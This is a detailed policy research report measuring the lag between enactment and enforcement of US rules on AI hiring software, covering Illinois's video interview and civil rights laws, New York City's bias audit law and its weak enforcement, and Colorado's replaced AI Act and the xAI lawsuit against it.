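The last hard case is an old general law that already covers the conduct. Title VII meets the test for enforceability, and it applied to employers decades before any of them bought résumé-ranking software. The leaders of four federal agencies have jointly declared that civil rights and consumer protection law contains no "AI exemption". If Title VII counted as the end date, the US lag for hiring software would be negative by more than 50 years, which is useless for forecasting how long a new rule takes.

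Old laws should therefore have their own rows and stay out of the main calculation. Their most useful date is the first penalty for misuse of the new tool, because it shows when the old protection started to work in practice. If a legislature amends an old law to name the new tool, as Illinois did in 2024, the amendment is a new duty with its own dates. A lag measured only to new, specific rules overstates how long people went without any legal protection, especially where the old law is strong, so each result should be labeled as the wait for a rule aimed at the tool.

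### The recording sheet

Each row of the sheet covers one duty in one jurisdiction. Here is the row for New York City's bias audit, shown vertically to save space. The law's separate duty to notify applicants would have its own row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | New York City |
| Duty | Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool without a bias audit from the past year and a public summary of its results |
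| Enactment | December 11, 2021 |
| Application | January 1, 2023 |
| Completed rules | July 5, 2023 |
| Start of enforcement | July 5, 2023 (earlier plan: April 15, 2023) |
| First penalty | None known |
| Enforcer | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection; city lawyers may also go to court |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation, $500 to $1,500 for each later one |
| Current status | In effect |

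The law does not give applicants a new right to sue, so the enforcer field lists only the city. It preserves any right to sue that they have under other laws.

The sheet lists status as of December 5, 2026, using the categories from Gaikwad and colleagues: in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed, and absent. It adds one more, replaced, for cases like Colorado's.

The sheet uses words instead of blanks because an empty field could mean several things. "Not needed" means that the law works without implementing rules. "Not yet" means that the event could still happen, so the case is right-censored for that date. "Never" means that the legislature replaced or repealed the law before the event happened. "None known" means that a search found nothing, which doesn't prove that nothing happened, especially for penalties, since agencies may settle cases quietly.

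Jurisdictions with no rule also get a row, as right-censored cases. Schwab and colleagues likewise recorded the confirmed absence of a provision as data.

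## Illinois: the 2019 video interview law and the 2024 civil rights amendment

Illinois enacted a law on AI in video interviews on August 9, 2019, ten months after Reuters reported on Amazon's biased recruiting models. Applicants in the state had no rule they could enforce against discriminatory hiring software until January 1, 2026, more than seven years after the Reuters story. The same legislator sponsored both laws. He filed his first bill on biased hiring software one day after the interview bill, so a late start does not explain why the second law took longer.

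### The video interview bill

Jaime Andrade Jr., a Democratic state representative from Chicago who chaired the House committee on cybersecurity and data analytics, learned about the technology in a graduate class on data analytics, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. The class was discussing employers that use facial expressions in hiring decisions, and Andrade decided that applicants had a right to know. Amazon's résumé models do not appear in that account. The law enacted ten months after the Reuters story therefore addressed a different problem, employers using AI to judge people without telling them.

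Andrade filed House Bill 2557 on February 13, 2019. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2557* (2019) records a House vote of 101 to 3 on March 27, a Senate vote of 58 to 0 on May 23, and a final House vote of 115 to 0 on May 29 to accept the Senate's changes. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on August 9, 177 days after Andrade filed it. The bill set no effective date, so it took effect on January 1, 2020, under the state's default rule for bills passed by May 31.

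Only the March vote drew any opposition, so Bloomberg Law's *‘Hiring Robots’ Restrictions Passed by Illinois Legislature* (2019) reported that the bill passed without a no vote. Mary Flowers, another Chicago Democrat, argued on the House floor that the software could discriminate and that the bill would give employers permission to use it. "You're giving them a way out," she said. Andrade replied that employers were already using it.

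The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* covers employers that ask applicants for Illinois jobs to record video interviews and then use AI to analyze them. Such an employer must:

- tell each applicant before the interview that AI may analyze the video
- explain beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses
- get the applicant's consent, and not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not given it
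- share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant
- delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks, and tell anyone else with a copy to do the same

The House had passed a stricter version. LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* (2019) reproduces the Senate's edits, several of which remove only a word or two:

| Duty | House version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
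| Notice | In writing, about analysis of facial expressions | In any form, about analysis of the video interview |
| Explanation | An information sheet on what characteristics the AI uses | Information on what general types of characteristics it uses |
| Consent | Written | In any form |
| Sharing | Only with people whose expertise is necessary | Also with people whose technology is necessary |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the end of hiring | Within 30 days of an applicant's request |

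The Illinois Chamber of Commerce asked for the change to the deletion rule. Its lobbyist, Tyler Diers, said that automatic deletion would stop employers from using the recordings to improve the software, and that some candidates might want to use a recording to apply again. Most of the other edits also made compliance easier, but the change from "facial expressions" to "video interview" probably made the law more durable. HireVue announced in 2021 that it would stop analyzing faces, and a notice duty limited to facial expressions would not have covered software that scores only what applicants say.

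Consent may not give applicants much control. The Act does not require employers to offer another kind of interview to people who withhold consent, and the law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in *New Privacy Protections Introduced in Illinois* (2019) that they need not consider applicants who refuse. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a Cornell professor of labor relations and law, supported the Act but told TechTarget that an applicant's weaker position makes any consent less meaningful.

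### A duty without a penalty

The Act sets no fine, names no agency to enforce it and gives applicants no express right to sue. Fisher Phillips pointed this out before the law applied and expected the legislature to fill the gaps. The same note wrongly told employers that consent had to be in writing, as in the House version, so the enacted text is a safer source for duties and dates. Illinois courts can sometimes infer a right to sue that a statute does not state, but no decision is known to have done so for this Act. No lawsuit or enforcement action under it is known in almost seven years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the Act sets no penalty for violations.

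Applicants who objected to AI video interviews sued under an older law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, filed in January 2022, they accused the company of illegally collecting and profiting from their biometric identifiers, Workforce Bulletin reports. Willner and Murphy (2022) explain in *Class Action Targeting Video Interview Technology Reminds Employers of Testing Risks* that the Act covers measurements such as scans of face geometry. It lets individuals sue, and RiskTemplate's *Illinois AI Video Interview Act* (2026) lists damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a willful or reckless one. The case shows that applicants were willing to go to court when a statute offered them something. But it concerns the collection of face data, and a win would not establish that HireVue's scores were unfair.

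In spring 2021, the legislature amended the video interview law to require some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants to the state's commerce department by December 31 each year. It did not add a penalty. The requirement applies only to employers that rely solely on the AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview, so an employer whose recruiters also review the results does not have to report, even if the recruiters almost always follow the software.

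Maryland enacted its own law on facial recognition in job interviews in 2020, between 15 and 27 months after the Reuters story, depending on the exact date. Illinois and Maryland both legislated on AI in interviews within about two years of the story, and both began with a single, easily described technology rather than hiring software in general.

### Five years of bills on bias

On February 14, 2019, the day after he filed the interview bill, Andrade filed House Bill 2991. It would have barred employers and lenders from using predictive analytics that included information correlated with an applicant's race or zip code, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2991* (2019). Both bills went to the House Labor and Commerce Committee on February 26. On March 6 the interview bill left the committee with a vote of 25 to 0, and House Bill 2991 went to a subcommittee. House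 Bill 2991 never reached the House floor and died when the session ended in January 2021, as did a near-identical bill from Andrade (*Bill Status of HB 3415*).

Andrade tried again in February 2021 with House Bill 1811. Flowers, who had opposed the interview bill, joined as a chief co-sponsor. The bill did not pass that year, but the House passed it 104 to 0 in March 2022, according to LegiScan's *IL HB1811*. It then went to the Senate's Assignments Committee and got no further. In *Andrade Bill Fighting Racial Bias in Predictive Data Analytics Passes House*, Andrade's office acknowledged that racial discrimination in hiring and credit was already illegal, but argued that predictive analytics can find variables that correlate with race and produce biased results without anyone using race directly.

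Andrade filed House Bill 3773, the version that became law, on February 17, 2023. It stalled within a month and came back in January 2024. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* shows that the House passed it 106 to 0 in April 2024, when it still covered lending. In May the Senate replaced the text, dropping the lending rules, adding a ban on AI with discriminatory effects and a duty to notify employees, and setting an effective date of January 1, 2026. The Senate passed the new text 57 to 0, and the House accepted it 100 to 15. Pritzker signed it on August 9, 2024, exactly five years after he signed the interview law.

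Both houses had passed the bill by May 24, so under the default rule it would have taken effect on January 1, 2025. The Senate chose a later effective date, which added a year to the lag.

### What the 2024 amendment forbids

House Bill 3773 amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination based on a protected class, such as race or sex. It is also a violation to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, or to use AI for covered decisions without telling employees. The covered decisions range from recruitment and hiring to discipline and discharge. The definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations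 or decisions. A résumé ranker fits that definition even if recruiters give its output little weight, whereas New York City's definition depends on how much weight the employer gives the software.

Like disparate impact liability under Title VII, the ban on discriminatory effects does not require proof of intent. But it does not specify how large a disparity must be to violate the law, or whether an employer can defend one as job related. SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers, describes the text as a blanket ban in *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* and suggests that the state's rules might define discrimination for algorithms. In July 2026, a bill that would write disparate impact standards into the Human Rights Act was awaiting the governor's signature, according to Miletich's *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*.

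The wording also leaves some doubt about job applicants. The ban and the notice duty protect "employees", which the Act defines as people who perform services for pay, apprentices, and applicants for apprenticeships. The definition doesn't mention ordinary job applicants. A court would probably include them, since a ban that covers recruitment and hiring makes little sense otherwise. Employers' lawyers already advise giving applicants notice. But an employer could still argue in the first case that the law doesn't cover applicants.

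The amendment relies on the Human Rights Act's existing enforcement system. A claimant must first file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights, and the case can then go to the Human Rights Commission or a circuit court. The Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog's *Illinois Now Regulates AI in Hiring* lists the remedies as actual damages, legal fees and costs, and orders that restore the person to the position they should have been in. Unlike the biometric law, the amendment sets no fixed sum per violation, so a rejected applicant has to show what they lost by being rejected.

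### Rules still unfinished

The legislature told the Illinois Department of Human Rights to write rules on when and how employers must give notice. The department had seventeen months between the amendment's enactment and the date the notice duty began. In December 2025, weeks before that date, it had only an informal draft, described in Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025). The department published a formal proposal on May 15, 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) set a hearing for June 10 and a comment deadline of June 29. It withdrew the proposal on June 2, saying it needed to continue working with other state agencies.

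*Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, describes rules that would have required employers to give notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, whether or not the tool raised any concern about discrimination. The notice would have gone to current and prospective employees, which would have settled the doubt about applicants as far as notice is concerned. It would have listed the product and its vendor, the decision involved, the data collected, the types of job, a contact person and the right to ask for an accommodation. The department gave no new timetable, and there is no known replacement proposal as of December 5, 2026.

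Employers can comply without the rules, if less confidently, because the statute itself bans discriminatory effects and requires notice. The duties therefore became enforceable on January 1, 2026, while the completion date for the notice rules is right-censored. The recording sheet for the main Illinois duties looks like this:

| Field | Video interviews: notice and consent | AI with discriminatory effects: ban | AI in employment decisions: notice |
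|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | August 9, 2019 | August 9, 2024 | August 9, 2024 |
| Application | January 1, 2020 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Completed rules | Not needed | Not needed | Not yet |
| Start of enforcement | Not yet | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| First penalty | None known | None known | None known |
| Enforcer | None named | Department of Human Rights, Human Rights Commission, private lawsuits | Same as for the ban |
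| Penalty | None stated | Damages, legal fees, court orders | Same as for the ban |
| Current status | In effect | In effect | In effect |

There is no known case under the 2024 amendment either, but that is weak evidence about how well it works. The amendment has applied for only eleven months, and a claim has to start as a charge with the department. The state recently lengthened the deadline for filing a charge, so complaints about tools employers used in early 2026 may still arrive.

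### Why disclosure came first

The interview law passed quickly partly because it required little of the companies it covered. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, supported it, and the chamber got the deletion change it wanted. An employer that ignored the law faced no obvious risk of a lawsuit. A ban that allows damages exposes employers to claims over tools whose effects they may not have measured, so they have more reason to lobby against it.

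The votes only partly support that explanation. No representative voted against a bias bill on the House floor until the Senate added the ban on discriminatory effects, and even then only 15 did. The earlier bills failed in committee or never got a Senate vote, and the official histories show where each bill stopped but not who stopped it. Opposition from lenders may also have slowed the law, since every earlier version restricted credit decisions and so gave them a reason to resist. The bill became law within three months of the Senate removing that part, but the same amendment changed so much else that it is impossible to tell how much this mattered.

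Andrade regarded disclosure as a first step, and told TechTarget in 2019 that he expected later legislation to let people sue if they believed they had been discriminated against. Flowers worried that a weak law would instead make the tools look legitimate. Illinois eventually passed the stronger law, which favors Andrade's view, but one state's record cannot show whether the interview law sped it up or delayed it by letting legislators feel they had dealt with the problem.

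## New York City's bias audit law

New York City's council took up a bill on hiring software on February 27, 2020, about six months after Illinois enacted its video interview law. The city's law went beyond disclosure by requiring an independent test of the software for bias, enforceable by fines. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, more than three years after the bill was introduced. No fines are known as of December 5, 2026.

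### The timetable and its delays

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 27, 2020 | Council Member Laurie Cumbo introduces the bill |
| November 2020 | The council's technology committee holds a hearing |
| November 10, 2021 | The council passes an amended bill |
| December 11, 2021 | The bill becomes law without the mayor's signature |
| September 23, 2022 | The department publishes its first draft rule |
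| November 4, 2022 | First hearing on the rule |
| December 9, 2022 | The department puts off enforcement to April 15, 2023 |
| December 23, 2022 | Second draft rule |
| January 1, 2023 | The law starts to apply |
| January 23, 2023 | Second hearing on the rule |
| April 6, 2023 | Final rule; the department puts off enforcement to July 5 |
| July 5, 2023 | The rule takes effect and enforcement begins |

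The longest delay was in the council, which took 622 days to pass the bill after it was introduced. The pandemic reached New York days after the bill's introduction and may explain why there was no hearing until November, but it doesn't obviously explain the year after that.

The amended text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, has a drafting stamp of 11:32 p.m. on November 1, 2021, and the council passed it nine days later. It voted under a message of necessity, in which the mayor certifies that a bill cannot wait the usual week between its final text and the vote. If the bill had not passed before a new mayor and council took office in January, its sponsors would have had to start again. That deadline may have mattered more than any new evidence about hiring tools.

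Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and a New York City bill becomes law if the mayor does nothing for thirty days. According to the city clerk's certificate in New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the mayor returned the bill unsigned on December 13, so sources that rely on the certificate will date enactment two days later than this report does.

The council then allowed 386 days before the law applied. For much of that time, there was no public guidance on what an audit was. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must include a test for disparate impact, but it does not describe the test or require anyone to write rules. When the department published its first draft, only 100 days remained. The notice for the second draft (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022) says the rule was missing from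 that year's regulatory agenda because the agency had not contemplated it when it published the agenda. Mayuga, then the commissioner, later told the council that the bias audit had been a new and undefined concept, and that the city's technology office had advised on the rules.

The two postponements had different immediate causes. The department blamed the first, from January 1 to April 15, on the high volume of public comments on its first draft, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Production*. The second draft drew 175 pages of written comments, almost as many as the first, and some of them led to further changes, according to JD Supra. The department finished the rule on April 6, nine days before enforcement was due to start, and moved the date to July 5, which gave employers 90 days to find an auditor and publish the results.

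These postponements added a total of 185 days, less than a third of the time the council took to pass the bill. The law was already in effect during the postponements, but the department had said it would not enforce the law yet.

### From a ban on sales to a duty on employers

The bill that Cumbo introduced would have banned the sale of hiring tools that had not undergone a bias audit. It would also have required employers to tell applicants about the use of algorithms in hiring decisions, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) reported that day. The law the council passed drops the ban on sales and requires employers and employment agencies that use the tools to obtain the audit. It places no duties on the companies that sell them.

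There is a reasonable case for the change. The city has clear authority over employers within its borders and much less over software companies based elsewhere, and discrimination law has always been about the employer's decision. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the first study to measure compliance with the law, makes both points. But it also notes that most employers lease these tools, and that typically neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can see the model's inner workings or training data. Employers therefore often lack the information they need to do the testing the law requires of them.

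The change from a ban on sales to a duty on use also means each employer has to work out whether the law covers its own use. A ban on sales would have applied to the product, so one audit could have come before hundreds of employers started using it.

The audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research on the public comments, which found that industry lobbying shaped both this list and the definition of a covered tool. The audit also measures only how often the tool favors each group, so it would not detect the unequal accuracy that Raghavan warned the council about at the 2020 hearing.

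Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool on them, and must let them request another selection process. Wright and colleagues point out that an employer has to grant the request only where some other law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the right by calling it a right to "opt out". CIO Dive explains that under the final rule, employers can post the notice on the careers section of their website instead of writing to applicants.

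### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The rule defines "substantially assist or replace" to cover software that decides alone, counts for more than any other single criterion, or overrules people's conclusions. Employers choose the weights, so they can control whether the second condition is met. Suppose an employer choosing whom to interview gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, and experience and a written test 30 percent each. The law applies, and it would still apply if the weights were 34, 33 and 33. It would not apply if each counted for a third, because the score would no longer outweigh the other two, although almost the same people would get interviews.

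Real hiring is usually less tidy than that, which gives employers even more room to argue. A recruiter with 1,000 applications might have time to read only 50, and choose the 50 that the software ranked highest. On a natural reading, the employer relied on the software alone to reject the other 950. But the employer could reply that the ranking was only a convenience, that the recruiter was free to keep reading, and that her own judgment counted for most. The rule does not clearly settle which interpretation is right.

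The law could hardly have avoided setting some threshold for how much a software score must influence a decision. Without one, a recruiter who glanced at a score and ignored it would need an annual audit. Regulators often let companies judge for themselves whether a rule covers them, as Wright and colleagues note, but here nobody else can easily check that judgment. Employers do not have to register their tools, file their audits with the city or explain why they decided they are exempt, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. Applicants cannot see how much weight a score carried.

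Employers used this latitude. When the consumer group Consumer Reports wrote to the employers in Wright and colleagues' sample, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company had published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Several others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which does not by itself exempt an employer from the law.

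### What researchers could find

Wright and colleagues collected their data between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and gave them a sample of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for a bias audit and a notice to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

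| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Even trained searchers clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average when looking for them. Most of the documents that students thought were audits were actually something else, such as diversity reports or privacy notices.

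The 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily breaking the law. Some might not have used such software, and others might have used it but decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't apply. Some might still have been looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Employers could also have sent notices by email, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, so it may not represent retail or warehouse hiring, where the use of these tools may differ.

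By September 2024, only about 25 companies had published audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The same report found that some employers had stopped using the tools to avoid the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The law probably changed some employers' behavior without any fines, though nobody knows how much.

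Gerchick and colleagues made the most thorough search, looking for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of position. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. An industry survey had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software, but not all such software scores people, so the gap between the two figures overstates the number of missing audits.

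Employers often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address, so some reports disappeared during the search. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

### Whether the published audits measure bias

In Wright and colleagues' collection, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.80, the four-fifths guideline, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below it. Most of the difference is probably because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. The 386 ratios came from just 13 distinct reports, about 30 each, because an audit must give figures for sex, for race and for combinations of the two. The nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine of the 13 reports. Gerchick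 and colleagues' collection is also larger and includes a later year.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how biased hiring tools are, because employers choose what to publish. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low published ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing under federal discrimination law. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore prefer breaking the posting rule to publishing it. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

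The data behind the published figures were often poor. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To show how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that a group could have had if everyone with missing data belonged to it:

- lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing)
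- highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

Suppose an audit records that a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 percent of the group it selected most often. The reported impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. Another 50 applicants gave no race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 / 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Assuming that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group being measured, 70 percent of the reported impact ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was still 28 percent.

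The rule allows audits to use test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too little historical data, and 16 percent of reports relied on test data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favor no group except by chance, so such an audit cannot show whether the tool is biased.

The rule also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools appeared to share some identical results. Pooling helps employers too small to produce a meaningful sample on their own. But employers can set different cutoffs on the same score, so a pooled ratio may hide a low ratio at one of them, much as the overall ratio in the pymetrics study hid low ratios in particular jobs. An applicant who reads an employer's published audit therefore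 often can't tell how that employer's own use of the tool affects people like them.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in an audit published on December 2, 2025 (2024-N-6). The audit covered the first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025.

Enforcement depended almost entirely on complaints, so the auditors called 311, the city's general hotline, to test whether complaints would get through. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received extremely few complaints and had not looked into why. The failed test calls make that low number even weaker evidence of compliance.

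The Comptroller's staff then repeated one of the department's own checks. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These are not court findings, and a single company can account for more than one of them. Still, a gap of that size is hard to explain by differences in judgment alone. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

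All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the home institutions of the two research teams, had compiled from published audits, so every company had at least tried to comply. Neither the department's check nor the Comptroller's recount of it could reveal an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing. That is probably the more serious violation and, given the incentives, may well be the more common one.

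The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, closer reviews and demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to researching the low number of complaints, searching for violations without a complaint, or fully investigating the potential violations the auditors found. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement as a result. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits and would gain from such enforcement, though their figures agree with DLA Piper's.

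The sources disagree on whether the department could have searched for violators. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller, in Timko and Schmidt's account, says that proactive enforcement is allowed. The text of the law is compatible with both. It creates no new power to demand documents, but it lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation without first receiving a complaint. The commissioner also has a general power to issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale. The department seems to have lacked staff, expertise and leads more than legal authority.

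### What changed in 2026

The council's next step, New York City's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The council passed it on December 18, 2025, and the mayor returned it unsigned on January 20. The law does not change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves.

The department has changed more. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner at the start of the year under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. He has a new Research and Analytics Division for data-heavy investigations, which could help with the expertise the department lacked. In a speech in the fall, he stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale lists his early priorities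 as pricing, subscriptions, worker protections and algorithmic decision-making, so the new staff have much to work on besides hiring tools.

None of this has yet led to a known penalty under the bias audit law. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions before mid-2025 as rare, so there may have been warnings or requests for corrections that never became public. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as a key development for employers.

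A reported June 2026 amendment to the hiring rule probably does not exist. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did issue final rules on June 23, 2026, but Epstein Becker Green reports that they concerned sick leave, and someone may have confused the two. In late July, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page on the city's rules website still listed the hiring rule as adopted, with an effective date of July 5, 2023, so the date for completed rules stays the same.

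## Colorado and California: a law replaced before it applied, and rules made by agencies

New York City delayed enforcement of its hiring law by six months without changing the duties it imposed. Colorado's legislature enacted the first broad American law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law whose duties start on January 1, 2027. California has no comparable statute, but two of its agencies wrote rules under powers they already had. One set has applied to hiring software since October 1, 2025.

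### Signed with reservations

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on April 10, 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it 37 days later, on May 17. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records final votes of 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. It gives the day of signing as the effective date, although the law's duties were not due to start until February 1, 2026.

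The bill had drawn objections before Polis signed it. Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills, and Connecticut's governor announced near the end that he would veto his state's version. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that Polis's administration had asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force. The attorney general's office, however, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Polis signed it anyway, but in his letter he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to amend the law if Congress did not act first.

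The 20 months before the law applied were meant for writing rules, but they also left time to reopen it. On June 13, 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself signed an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024) promising to revise the law before it took effect. They planned to narrow its definition of AI and move from disclosure in advance to investigation afterwards, and said they were open to delays. The letter gave companies good reason to put off complying.

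A task force then met for about a year, but the talks collapsed and the legislative session ended in May 2025 with the law unchanged, according to the Kiowa County Press. That August, Polis added AI to the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a billion-dollar budget gap. Lawmakers cut back two rival bills until each only delayed the law. The one that passed, still titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems," moved the start date to June 30, 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Polis signed it on August 28. The Colorado Sun (2025) described the delay as a final chance to adjust the law in the 2026 session.

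### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to block the law (*X.AI LLC v. Weiser*). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports six constitutional claims, most of them about free speech and equal protection. On speech, xAI argues that building a model is expression, and that a duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state. According to the complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), the law would "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

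The US Justice Department joined the case with its own complaint, arguing that the law violates equal protection by both compelling and authorizing discrimination by race and sex (summarized in Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). "Authorizing" probably refers to the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

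No court has ruled on either argument. Within weeks all three parties asked the judge to suspend the deadlines, and on April 27 he agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects companies from penalties and investigation for anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI agreed to wait until Weiser finished writing rules before filing that request, so the pause had no fixed end.

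Rodriguez introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it 13 days after its introduction, on May 14.

The lawsuit continued after the law it challenged was repealed. EPIC noted that the replacement removes many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of the claims moot. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could still delay the new law. The latest account, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), describes the case as continuing on October 8 and enforcement as suspended. That suspension applied to the 2024 law, and Weiser has been preparing to enforce its successor. No ruling on an injunction is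 known as of December 5, 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old duties, but its last sections delay the repeal until January 1, 2027, six months after those duties were due to begin. Read literally, the 2024 law therefore applies from June 30 through December 31, 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce it, though, and the court's order stops him from seeking penalties. Jenner & Block describes the parties' agreement as protecting only xAI, so other companies may in theory have been exposed, but there is no known action against any of them.

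### Two laws, duty by duty

Both laws cover software that influences important decisions about people, including hiring, lending, housing and insurance. They put duties on developers, who make or sell the software, and deployers, who use it. The 2024 duties below come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024).

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
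| Risk program | Deployers run one and keep it up to date | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Report discovered discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
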